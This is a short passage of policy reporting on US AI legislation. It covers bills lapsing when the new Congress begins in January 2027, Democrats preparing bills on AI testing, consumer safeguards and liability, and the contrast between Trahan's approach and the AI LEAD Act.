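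Bills the current Congress does not pass will lapse when the next one begins in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. They are preparing bills on independent testing and consumer protection that may also clarify when AI companies are liable, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). The report did not name a specific bill, so it is unclear whether Democrats would follow Trahan in making even careful developers pay or divide liability more as the AI LEAD Act does.
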